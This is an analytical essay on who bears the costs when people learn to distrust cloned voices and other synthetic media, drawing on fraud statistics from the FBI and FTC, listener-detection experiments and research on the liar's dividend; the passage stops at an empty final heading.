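# Who pays the adaptation costs when society learns to distrust synthetic media

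## What does it cost to stop trusting voices and recordings?

Synthetic media are audio, images or video generated or altered with AI to appear genuine. The kind that matters on the telephone is the voice clone, an AI imitation of a particular person's voice that can be made from a short recording. When convincing imitations were rare, a familiar voice was decent evidence of who was calling, and families, banks and employers relied on it. Imitations are now cheap to make, and people are learning not to take a voice or a recording as proof. As a result, they spend time on checks, payments are delayed, and some genuine calls go unanswered. The adaptation cost of synthetic media is everything that people and institutions spend or lose in this adjustment, apart from the money that criminals steal.

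The case of Sharon Brightwell, of Dover, Florida, shows both the theft and the adjustment. It appears in *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026), a Senate Aging Committee staff report that the committee has not formally adopted. In July 2025, Brightwell, who was 82, answered a call and heard sobbing from someone she took for her daughter. The caller said she had hit a pregnant woman while texting at the wheel. A man posing as the daughter's lawyer then asked for $15,000 in cash as bail, and told Brightwell not to tell her bank the reason because it could affect her daughter's credit, according to WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice* (2025). She withdrew the money, put it in a box and handed it to a driver who came to the house. She then got another call demanding $30,000 more. Her real daughter had been at work. The daughter's son, who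 was with Brightwell, realised what was happening only when his mother texted him on her lunch break, by her account in The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice*.

This is a distress scam, also called a grandparent scam, in which a criminal poses as a relative in an emergency and asks for money. The committee staff make the use of a voice clone sound more certain than it is. Their source, FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*, notes that detectives had not publicly confirmed the use of AI. The AI Incident Database's *Sharon Brightwell* entry describes the voice only as "purportedly" cloned. The belief that the voice was cloned rests on what Brightwell heard, and people fell for distress scams before voice cloning existed.

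A family that believes a voice can be faked will change its habits whether or not this particular voice was fake. Brightwell's family now urges others to agree on a private code word, and to hang up and call back if the caller cannot give it. Her bank has a harder problem. The scammers told her to hide the purpose of the withdrawal, which suggests they expected a cashier to ask. To catch the next case, the bank would have to question or delay everyone who withdraws a large sum in cash, and most of them will have an honest reason. The phone company may also have work to do, but the accounts conflict. WFLA reported that the call seemed to come from the daughter's number, while FOX 13 reported that it came from a different one. If WFLA is right, the company would need a way to tell real caller numbers from false ones, and it would sometimes make mistakes. The $15,000 loss does not include the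 time and effort that families, banks and phone companies spend on these precautions.

### How a voice clone works

Senate Aging Committee staff describe a typical voice-cloning system as a chain of three neural networks. The first, a speaker encoder, takes a recording, often the soundtrack of a social media video. It extracts the traits that distinguish the speaker, such as tone, accent and speech patterns, and turns them into a compact numerical description of the voice. A synthesis network then uses that description to predict how the voice would pronounce the user's text. Its output is usually a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Finally, a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a sound wave that a phone can carry.

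Developers train these networks in advance on many speakers, so the system starts with a general model of how voices vary and needs only enough of a new voice to place it within that model. The committee staff say this takes "as little as a few seconds" of publicly available audio, which a voicemail greeting would supply. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Barrington and colleagues on clones of this sort. Listeners recognised an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time, and they took the clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80 per cent of the time. These listeners were trying to judge the voices, unlike someone who answers a call from what sounds like a crying relative.

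Hardly anyone can prevent others from getting a few seconds of their voice, so staying quiet online is a poor defence against voice cloning. The people who listen, or the companies that handle their calls, have to adapt instead.

### Three kinds of cost

Economists and computer scientists who study cybercrime have already worked out how to keep accounts for this sort of thing. In 2012 Anderson, Barton and colleagues, in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, answered a request from the UK Ministry of Defence, whose chief scientist wanted to know which figures deserved belief. A report for the Cabinet Office had put the yearly cost to Britain at £27 billion, and experts widely disbelieved it. Anderson and colleagues proposed a simple sum:

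cost to society = direct losses + indirect losses + defence costs

What the criminals earn is not a further term, because the victims' losses already include it.

Direct loss is the money or property that a fraud takes from its victim, in this case Brightwell's $15,000. Anderson and colleagues define it more broadly, including the victim's distress and the hours spent resetting accounts, though they mostly leave distress out of their figures because it is hard to measure. Official statistics are closer to the narrow definition. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which publishes yearly US figures on reported online crime, concentrates on money that moves from a victim's account to a criminal.

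Defence costs are the money, time and effort spent preventing fraud, whether or not an attack comes. To guard against synthetic media, Xavier recommends that organisations confirm any sensitive request through a second, independent channel. If an executive asks for a transfer on a video call, the employee rings a number already on file, or has the executive approve a prompt on their own phone. The check adds a few minutes to every such request, although false ones are rare.

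Indirect costs are the harm from lost trust. In Anderson and colleagues' examples from online banking, customers who no longer trust it go back to the counter, and the bank has to keep paying for branch staff and cheque clearing. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, October 2026) describes a newer example, in which scammers imitated a particular sheriff. Anyone who has heard of the case has a reason to doubt the next call from a sheriff's office. If a resident hangs up on a deputy with a real warning, there is a loss even though nobody has stolen anything or bought a security product. The same doubt can help a liar pass off a genuine recording as fake.

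The line between defence costs and indirect costs is not always clear. Anderson and colleagues count an important email that a spam filter wrongly discards as a defence cost, because a protective measure caused the loss. A genuine call that someone ignores out of general suspicion is an indirect cost. If a daughter in real trouble forgets the code word and her mother hangs up on her, the harm could be counted under either heading. The choice doesn't change the total, as long as such cases are not left out because they are hard to classify.

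The terms need separate accounts because they can differ enormously in size. In Anderson and colleagues' most striking case, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners around $2.7 million. Worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion. If the rest of that year's spam paid equally well, all the senders together made about $8 million, and prevention probably cost more than a hundred times as much.

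The researchers repeated the exercise seven years later, in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, and found much the same pattern. Payment fraud and similar offences cost the typical citizen tens of dollars a year, and purely computer-based crimes cost tens of cents. Defending against the infrastructure behind both cost tens of dollars. They again advised spending less on anticipating cybercrime and more on catching the people who commit it. In *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, a summary on their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, they named two growing offences that depend on deceiving a person. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive, colleague or supplier to redirect an organisation's payment. In authorised push payment fraud, the criminal tricks the victim into making the transfer personally.

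The spam ratio can't be applied directly to voice clones. Spam earns its senders very little per message, and software filters it in bulk. A distress scam can take a retired couple's savings in an afternoon, so direct losses will probably make up a larger share of the total cost. But much of the defence against cloned voices is ordinary people's attention, which doesn't appear in any budget.

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), the newest large estimate, puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. About $100 billion of that is defence spending, which the paper approximates using global spending on cybersecurity. It leaves out indirect costs, including "erosion of trust in digital systems", because any estimate would rely too heavily on judgement. That is sensible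 if the aim is a defensible number, but it means the total includes nothing for a family's code word or an unanswered call from a real deputy.

### Paying for a harm that someone else could prevent

If Brightwell's family is right that scammers cloned her daughter's voice from videos on Facebook or a similar site, several parties had a chance to stop the fraud. The maker of the cloning tool could have checked that the speaker consented. If the caller's number was false, the phone company could have blocked the call. The bank could have held the withdrawal for a day. Brightwell could have hung up and called her daughter, but she had the least time to think and the worst information of them all. She also lost the money. Her family then appealed for donations online, which moved some of the loss to friends and strangers who could not have prevented it.

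Economists call this kind of cost an externality because one party imposes it on others without having to pay it. A company that sells voice cloning without checking consent keeps the subscription fee, while people who may never have heard of the company have to use code words, call-backs and second channels to verify who is speaking. The company need not intend any harm, but because these costs do not appear in its accounts, it has little financial reason to reduce them. Anderson and colleagues describe the same arrangement in botnets, where criminals run their business on other people's computers and society bears the indirect and defence costs.

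Externalities distort both who pays for protection and how much of it there is. Anderson and colleagues observe that a company will invest in protection only to the extent that this reduces its own direct costs. A government can take a wider view and keep spending on collective defences such as policing as long as each extra pound reduces total direct and indirect losses by at least a pound. If the government does not do this, and each company considers only its own costs, individuals have to make up the shortfall by protecting themselves one at a time.

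A party can also reduce its losses by passing them on to others. Anderson and colleagues suspected that part of the fall in British banks' reported card losses after 2008 came from "more vigorous dumping of liability on merchants and cardholders". They were wary of the phrase "identity theft" for a similar reason. When a criminal impersonates a customer to a bank, saying that the customer's identity was stolen, rather than that the bank was defrauded, presents the loss as the customer's. Voice impersonation can be described in the same two ways. A fall in one institution's fraud figures is therefore weak evidence that fraud has fallen, unless somebody has also checked whether the losses moved elsewhere. Nothing ordinarily ensures that losses fall on the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply, which legal scholars call the least-cost avoider.

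### Will people simply adjust?

People often respond to worries about synthetic media by saying that the public will get used to it, as it did to edited photographs. Most adults now know that a picture may be retouched, and people still use photographs. This expectation is reasonable up to a point, and research on AI policy offers a more careful version of it.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while holding fixed what the capability is and how widely it has spread. They picture a chain that runs from the development of a system through its diffusion and use to an initial harm and then to the wider impact. Adaptation acts on the later links. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, for instance through a credible threat of prosecution. Defence takes the attempt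 as given and lowers its chance of success, and a code word or a payment hold would count. Remedy limits the damage once the harm has happened, as compensation does. (Defence is a narrower word here than in "defence costs", which also cover policing.)

Rules for the makers of cloning tools mostly fall outside this definition of adaptation, because they change what the tools can do or who can get them. Asking only how society should adapt to voice clones therefore excludes the toolmakers from the people who might pay. Bernardi and colleagues do not intend this exclusion. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI systems, and say they worry that readers will mistake it for a substitute.

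They also write that some adjustment happens by default, but not enough to avoid the need for deliberate action and considerable investment. One of their examples is the fall in pedestrian deaths in Britain, which came partly from speed limits and road safety campaigns as well as from more careful walkers. They do not discuss who bears the inconvenience. Deaths can fall because drivers slow down or because parents stop letting their children walk to school, and the casualty figures could look the same in both cases.

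Edited photographs are an easy precedent because a reader who misjudges a picture in a magazine usually loses nothing. A mother who doubts that the sobbing voice on the phone is her child's has to decide within minutes, and either mistake could be terrible. People will no doubt adjust to that too, but it is unclear who will have to do the adjusting and how much they will lose.

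## How much money is lost to cloned voices and other synthetic media?

The first official US figures came out in April 2026, when the FBI put a dollar figure on AI-related scams for the first time in its yearly report on internet crime (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* counts 22,364 complaints in 2025 that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2 per cent of the just over one million complaints of every kind, and 4 per cent of the $20.877 billion in total losses.

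Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million, or 71 per cent, and has little to do with a familiar voice on the phone. The FBI describes investment scammers using AI to hold thousands of conversations at once and to fake videos and voices of celebrities endorsing an investment. Business email compromise accounts for $30 million. Distress scams, the kind that caught Sharon Brightwell, account for just over $5 million, or about 0.6 per cent. At $15,000 each, that would be about 330 cases like hers nationwide.

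| Type of fraud | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of AI-flagged losses | AI-flagged share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0m | 70.8% | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3m | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Tech support | 574 | $19.5m | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance (includes distress scams) | 626 | $19.0m | 2.1% | 2.0% |
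| Employment | 691 | $12.6m | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1m | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| All complaints mentioning AI | 22,364 | $893.3m | 100% | 4.3% |

The FBI gives the $5 million figure in its section on AI, but does not make clear whether it covers all distress scams or only complaints that mention AI. Cloned voices also appear in other rows. Criminals use them to request wire payments from companies, and some job applicants disguise their voices in online interviews. But those rows also include AI-written emails, chat scripts and fake profiles, and the FBI has no separate category for voice clones. Its figures therefore can't give a total for cloned voices or for synthetic media as a whole.

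The breakdown by crime type also doesn't add up to the total. Its rows, including the smaller ones left out of the table above, sum to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, which leaves nearly 8,900 complaints and $95 million unaccounted for. The appendices don't directly explain the gap. Each complaint has one crime type, and the AI label becomes available only after someone has chosen the crime type, so the rows should match the total. But the main table for all complaints has the same problem, with rows that fall about 240,000 short of the million. According to an appendix, analysts review complaints and apply a crime type "as appropriate". The most likely reason for the gap, though this is speculative, is that many complaints never get one.

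Distress scams probably don't account for much of the missing money. In its cryptocurrency section, the FBI reports $742 million in losses from complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency, but its AI breakdown lists only $659 million for the same combination. That $83 million difference could explain most of the gap, and cryptocurrency losses come mainly from investment fraud.

People aged 60 and over filed 14 per cent of the complaints that mentioned AI and bore 39 per cent of the losses, or about $112,000 per complaint, against $28,000 for everyone else. The second figure includes complaints from people who gave no age, which make up more than a fifth of all IC3 complaints. If a similar share of the AI complaints lack an age, older people filed nearer 18 per cent of those with a known age. The $112,000 average is a poor guide to what a typical older victim loses, because a few very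 large losses can raise it considerably. The FBI gives no median.

### What a mention of AI proves

The AI label means only that the complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". This can mislead in both directions.

Many victims of AI fraud don't mention AI when they report it, because they don't know the scammer used it. Barrington and colleagues' listeners often missed artificial voices even when they were trying to spot them. Most victims never report the fraud to the authorities. For reasons like these, SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) called the total "a floor, not a ceiling".

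The total may include losses that didn't involve AI, so it isn't necessarily a minimum. If Brightwell had filed a complaint, her belief that the voice was cloned would have been enough for the AI label, whether or not she was right. The total could also include losses on a fake trading platform that advertised "AI-powered" returns, even if the scammers used no AI.

The FBI makes a weak argument for the undercount. It compares the $632 million lost to investment scams with a reported link to AI with the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams as a whole, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be right, but the gap would look the same if most of those scams involved no AI. The undercount is probably the larger of the two errors, because few victims of any fraud complain, but we can't confirm that from the complaints alone.

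There is also no trend yet, because the FBI did not record the label in 2023 or 2024. Some of any increase in the 2026 figures will come from people who have heard about voice clones and now suspect one, so public warnings could raise the count even if criminals cloned no more voices than before.

### How far to scale up

The usual way to correct for under-reporting is to multiply the reported losses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, does this for fraud of all kinds, and publishes enough of its method to show how much the result depends on the multiplier. People aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, but the FTC estimates that they actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion (*Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025*, 2025).

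The reporting rates come from a study by one of its economists, Devesh Raval, who took the customer records from nine FTC cases and checked how many of the people in them had complained. In cases with average losses below $1,000, 2.0 per cent had. In cases with higher average losses, 6.7 per cent had. Dividing reported losses by the reporting rate gives an estimate of all losses:

estimated losses = reported losses ÷ share of losses that victims report

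None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so the study gives no reporting rate for the largest losses. The FTC therefore makes two estimates. For the high one, it applies the 6.7 per cent rate to every loss of $1,000 or more. For the low one, it assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it. The calculation for people of all ages follows.

| Size of loss | Reported in 2024 | Low estimate | High estimate |
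|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154m | $7.7bn (2.0% reported) | $7.7bn (2.0% reported) |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791m | $11.8bn (6.7% reported) | $11.8bn (6.7% reported) |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8bn | $11.8bn (100% reported) | $176bn (6.7% reported) |
| Total | $12.7bn | $31.3bn | about $196bn |

The two totals differ only because of the bottom row, which covers losses of $10,000 or more. Only 13 per cent of people who reported a loss had lost that much, but they account for 93 per cent of the money. Each dollar they reported counts as one dollar in the low estimate, which assumes that every loss of this size is reported. It counts as about fifteen in the high estimate, which assumes that large losses are reported no more often than small ones. Neither assumption is believable. Some people who lose their savings are too ashamed to tell anyone, but it would be odd if people with losses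 that large were no likelier to report them than someone who lost $1,500.

To get the range for older people, the FTC takes their share of the losses in each row, assuming that people who didn't give their age were as old, on average, as others who lost similar amounts. The range isn't quite comparable with the $2.4 billion reported, which excludes IC3 complaints and people who gave no age, while the estimates include some of both. Counted the same way as the estimates, older people's reported losses were about $5.3 billion, so correcting for under-reporting multiplies them by roughly two to fifteen, rather than by four to thirty-four.

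The range has since widened. For 2025, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) gives a range of $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion, compared with $3 billion in reported losses. Large losses have also become more important. Six per cent of older victims who reported a loss lost at least $100,000, and they accounted for 70 per cent of the money, according to *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (Inland News Today, 2026).

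The FTC's figures don't separate out cloned voices. The agency sorts reports by type of fraud, contact method and payment method, so it counts a call from a cloned voice with other phone calls. The closest category is imposter scams, in which a criminal pretends to be someone else. People of all ages reported losing $3.5 billion to these scams in 2025 (FTC, 2026). Most of the impostors the agency describes pose as banks, businesses or government offices, and don't need to sound like anyone in particular.

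Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) scales up the FBI's 2025 figure for AI-enabled fraud from $893 million to $6.3 billion. The federation's figures for AI fraud, all online crime and cryptocurrency losses are each about seven times the FBI's. Using a single multiplier means assuming that victims of AI fraud report at the same rate as everybody else, and it also multiplies any complaints that mention AI by mistake. The $6.3 billion is already in the $148 billion, because the FBI's AI label overlaps with its crime types, although the federation writes that AI fraud "added another" $6.3 billion.

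### One in four

The best-known figures on voice cloning come from surveys. In 2023 McAfee, which sells security software, reported that one in four adults had experience of an AI voice scam, and that 77 per cent of victims had lost money. More recently Hiya, which sells call screening, reported that one in four Americans had received a deepfake voice call. Both companies profit when people worry about such calls, which is a reason to check how they produced their figures.

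McAfee surveyed 7,054 adults in seven countries. One in ten said that a voice scam had happened to them, and another 15 per cent said that it had happened to someone they knew. The combined figure of "one in four" isn't a rate of victimisation, because several people can report the same scam. If one grandmother gets a call and tells nine relatives, all ten can truthfully say that they have experience of a voice scam.

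The 77 per cent comes from only about 700 people, one in ten of the 7,054, or around 100 per country. It is also suspiciously high, since only 26 per cent of people aged 60 and over who reported a fraud to the FTC in 2024 had lost any money. The likely reason is that many people discover a scam by losing money. The 77 per cent can't be the chance that a cloned call succeeds, because someone who hangs up on an odd-sounding call may never learn that the voice was a clone, and so would not appear among the victims.

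If one American adult in ten had received a cloned-voice call and 77 per cent of them had lost money, about 20 million people would have lost money to voice clones by 2023. The $5 million in losses that the FBI recorded for distress scams in 2025 would be 25 cents per victim. The survey asked about any time in the past, while the FBI counted a single year, and under-reporting is severe, but these factors seem unlikely to explain such a large difference.

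Hiya's figure is about calls received, so it could be roughly right even if very few people lost money. But respondents have to judge for themselves which calls were fake. Someone who answers a hundred calls from strangers in a year and mistakes one for a deepfake will truthfully answer yes without having received any cloned calls. Others will answer no because a deepfake fooled them. The survey measures how many people think they have heard a deepfake, which is useful for studying distrust but is of little use for measuring fraud.

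### Why a few answers can make billions

Surveys that ask for dollar amounts have a worse problem, which Microsoft researchers examined in Florêncio and Herley (2016), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*. To estimate a national total, a survey firm adds up the losses that respondents claim and multiplies by the size of the population divided by the number of respondents:

estimated total = (population ÷ respondents) × sum of claimed losses

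When a survey of 1,000 people is used to estimate losses for a population of 200 million, each dollar a respondent claims to have lost adds $200,000 to the national estimate. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion. In a 2006 FTC survey of identity theft, analysts threw out two answers from a sample of about 5,000. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it.

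Florêncio and Herley explain that errors in loss surveys don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero, while there is no limit on how much someone can exaggerate. Fraud is also rare, so a few false reports can distort the results. If 1 per cent of people have suffered a particular fraud and another 1 per cent falsely say they have, half of the apparent victims are fictional, and a bigger survey won't help. Victims may also be more likely than others to respond. If they are five times as likely, the survey will find about five times the true rate.

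Genuine losses vary so much between victims that a survey can mislead even when people answer honestly. In one survey of 4,000 people that the pair examined, the phishing estimate was based on about three victims. They conclude that "no faith whatever" can be placed in the findings of such surveys. That seems too harsh for a question like "did you get a call?", where no single answer can outweigh the rest, though invented stories and uneven response can still distort the results.

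A single false claim distorts complaint totals less than it distorts survey estimates. A false claim of $50,000 to IC3 adds only $50,000 to the total. Scaling up the total raises that error to about $350,000 with the Consumer Federation's multiplier and $750,000 with the FTC's high one, which is still far smaller than the error it would cause in a survey of a thousand people.

A single large loss can also distort the AI figures. In early 2024 Hong Kong police reported that an employee of a multinational company, later identified as the engineering firm Arup, had paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) after a video call with fake versions of colleagues. That is almost as much as was lost in all 135 US complaints of business email compromise that mentioned AI in 2025, so one such fraud in the United States would have nearly doubled the FBI's figure for that year.

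National totals for all scams are also a poor guide to losses from cloning. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre put reported losses at A$2.03 billion in 2024, about a quarter less than the year before. Over the same period, losses reported to the FBI rose from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion. Criminals in both countries could get the same cloning tools, so something else must have driven at least one of these changes.

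Losses to distress scams in the United States can at least be roughly estimated. If victims report 6.7 per cent of their losses, the FBI's $5 million in reported losses implies a total of $75 million. At 2 per cent, the lowest rate the FTC uses, the total is $250 million. Either estimate could be several times too low if the $5 million covers only complaints that mention AI, and neither includes clones of executives or officials. Still, $250 million is only about $2 a year for each American household, or eight minutes of time valued at $15 an hour. A family could easily spend longer than that agreeing on a code word and making sure everyone remembers it.

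## What is lost when genuine calls and recordings are doubted?

People who listen for fakes can mistakenly trust a cloned voice or treat a genuine call as fake. Fraud statistics don't include the second mistake, a false alarm.

A listener has to decide how artificial a voice must sound before hanging up. Someone who hangs up at the first odd syllable will catch more clones, but will also hang up on more relatives with a bad connection. Being more patient reduces those mistakes but lets more clones through. To make fewer mistakes of both kinds, the listener needs a better ear or some information besides the voice.

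Most calls are genuine, so doubting even a small share of them can produce many false alarms. Suppose people get 1,000 urgent calls that seem to come from relatives, and 10 use cloned voices. If people catch 60 per cent of the fakes and doubt 20 per cent of the genuine calls, they stop 6 scams and doubt 198 genuine calls, so about 3 per cent of their suspicions are correct. These numbers are invented, and 10 clones in 1,000 is probably too many. With only one, people would doubt about 200 genuine calls for a 60 per cent chance of stopping a scam.

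### How often people take a real voice for a fake

Listeners in one experiment did worse than the 20 per cent in that example. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) used a commercial tool to clone the voices of 220 American speakers. They played clips averaging about five seconds, half of them real, to 300 people recruited online, who had to say whether each voice was real or AI-generated. The listeners missed 39 per cent of the clones and judged 32.6 per cent of the genuine voices to be AI-generated.

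Longer and less scripted speech was easier to judge. The published version of *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* describes a small follow-up with 30 new listeners, whose median accuracy was 57 per cent for speech read aloud and 77 per cent for unscripted speech. The researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. That may help, though a scammer can avoid such questions by keeping the cloned voice brief, as in Sharon Brightwell's case, where a man posing as a lawyer took over after the sobbing.

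For *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues wrote four short, realistic phone-scam scripts, about a bank, a tax bill, a lottery and a prize, and had human speakers and AI voices deliver each one both calmly and urgently. Twenty-two Americans judged the 16 clips and got 37.5 per cent right. The researchers call this worse than guessing, but they let people answer "unsure" and counted that as wrong, so the score shouldn't be compared with a coin toss. Their clip-by-clip results imply that listeners judged between 27 and 44 per cent of the AI clips to be AI, and between 40 and 49 per cent of the human clips, so they may well have suspected the human voices more often than the AI ones.

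These rates are very rough because the study used only 22 listeners, two human speakers and generic AI voices instead of clones. The human clips were also scam scripts, which exposes a problem with listening for AI at all. A listener can correctly decide that a caller is human and still not know whether the caller is honest.

The largest of these experiments suggests that false alarms are becoming more common. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online game, in which half of the clips were real, and compared them with results from the same game in 2021. Players caught 71.2 per cent of the fakes, about the same as the 72.9 per cent five years earlier. But the share of real clips that they believed fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust authentic speech. (Müller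 also has a post at Resemble AI, which sells speech synthesis.)

That conclusion may be right, but the game can't establish it, because the clips changed between the two rounds. For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played the same 40 real voices to two groups of 50 British listeners. The group that heard them mixed with generic AI voices, which were fairly easy to spot, judged the real voices human 81 per cent of the time. The group that heard them mixed with voice clones did so only 62 per cent of the time. Both groups had lived through the same years of news about deepfakes, so that news doesn't explain the difference. The players in 2026 may likewise have doubted real speech only because the fakes in the game had improved.

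If better fakes make real voices less believable within a single laboratory session, they could also make honest callers less believable outside the laboratory, at least to people who know that some of the voices they hear are fake.

The table applies each experiment's error rates to the 1,000 urgent calls.

| Error rates from | Clones caught, of 10 | Genuine calls doubted, of 990 | Genuine calls doubted per clone caught |
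|---|---|---|---|
| The invented example | 6.0 | 198 | 33 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 6.1 | 323 | 53 |
| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | 7.3 | 270 | 37 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 7.1 | 355 | 50 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices only | 4.2 | 376 | 90 |

In the last row, listeners called 42 per cent of the clones AI and 38 per cent of the real voices, so they could hardly tell them apart. Psychologists measure this ability with a number called d′ ("d prime"):

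d′ = z(share of fakes caught) − z(share of genuine voices doubted)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of zero means the listener can't tell clones from real voices. Lavan and colleagues' listeners averaged 0.10 with clones, while Barrington and colleagues' overall rates give about 0.7. d′ separates how well people hear the difference from how suspicious they are. If listeners with a d′ of 0.7 wanted to doubt only 5 per cent of genuine calls, they would catch about 2 of the 10 clones. To catch 9, they would have to doubt roughly 700 of the 990 real relatives.

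Practice makes listeners slightly better at detecting fakes. Müller and Choong's players learned the right answer after every clip, and their accuracy rose from 67 per cent in the first five rounds to 71 per cent after fifteen. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment with English and Mandarin speech in which hearing examples of deepfakes beforehand helped only slightly. Software does better, but when fakes are rare, it too can flag more genuine calls than fakes. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5 per cent of the time. If it made both kinds of mistake equally often, it would catch 9 of the 10 clones but also flag 54 genuine calls.

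None of these rates comes from real phone calls between relatives. The participants judged strangers' voices and knew that some were fake, which presumably made them more suspicious than someone answering the phone at home. A mother also knows her daughter's voice, although crying and a poor line would make it harder to recognise. The real false alarm rate is therefore probably well below a third for most people today. How far it rises depends partly on what people hear about deepfakes.

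### Warnings make people doubt real recordings too

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested the kind of warning that appears in news reports. In their first experiment, about 1,400 Americans watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Some saw the real recording and others saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group first read that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. On a seven-point scale, the warning made viewers 0.5 points more inclined to call the deepfake fake. Its effect on the real video was at least as large, at 0.73 points.

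The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect abortion rights. The warning raised the share of viewers who agreed that the clip was a deepfake from 24.2 to 34.6 per cent. Although viewers had just watched Romney make this promise, the share who said he had ever supported access to abortion was also 14 percentage points lower with the warning.

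Ternovski and colleagues placed the warning directly above the video and asked their questions within minutes, so their experiments don't show how long the doubt lasts. Broader experiments on misinformation suggest it may be brief. Researchers showed about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news items about misinformation. In the United States and Poland, most of these lowered belief in false claims, but many also lowered belief in true ones. In Hong Kong, the effects were too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, both the protection against false claims and the added doubt about true ones had gone. A single warning may therefore do little lasting damage, but a campaign that repeats its warnings to maintain the protection will also renew the doubt.

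Some training seems to avoid the problem. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), short tips helped people detect fake images without making them more suspicious of real ones. The tips described specific visual flaws that reliably distinguish fakes, whereas Ternovski and colleagues warned people only that fakes exist. An equivalent flaw is hard to find in a voice on the telephone. Bhatti and colleagues' listeners treated "um", pauses and audible breaths as signs of a human, but the researchers had deliberately added these to the AI clips. Barrington and colleagues' listeners often relied on background noise, which did not help. Until there is a dependable cue, advice to "listen carefully" will mostly make people more suspicious of everyone.

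Warnings can also fail to stop people from relying on fake videos. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), most participants relied on a video when judging someone's guilt even after an explicit warning that it was fake, including some who said they believed the warning. The framing of the task may have encouraged this.

### Who gains from the doubt

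People can also exploit doubt about genuine recordings. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage someone gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. The excuse becomes more believable as the public learns that recordings can be fabricated.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling a real scandal fake, in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving one of four politicians, and some then read a false denial from that politician. One version of the denial stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. Both won support when people had read about the scandal in text. According to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*,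 44 per cent of those who had read about the scandal in one experiment declined to support the politician, and the false denial cut this to between 32 and 34 per cent. False denials also worked better than an apology.

When people had watched a video of a politician in the act, the politician generally regained no support by calling the footage fake, except in one experiment where the politician blamed opponents. The false claims didn't reduce trust in the media either, though Schiff and colleagues had expected them to. The researchers tested text and video but not sound alone, so we don't know whether a recorded phone call would withstand such claims as well as a video or as poorly as a newspaper report.

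A newer experiment did find a liar's dividend for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of an American politician slurring a speech. Those who then read a claim that the clip was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 among those who read an apology. They were also more likely to think the video had been manipulated.

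Comparing the lie with an apology makes lying look more effective, because apologizing for being drunk at work confirms the misconduct. Schiff and colleagues used a harder test, comparing lying about a video with saying nothing. In Grohmann and colleagues' own analysis, belief that the video was fake accounts for only about a sixth of the advantage. Most of the rest could be the benefit of not confessing. The two sets of results are compatible if video still convinces most viewers but denial works better than admission. The liar's dividend would then be smaller than Chesney and Citron feared, though it could grow as fakes improve.

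### Whose recordings do people doubt first?

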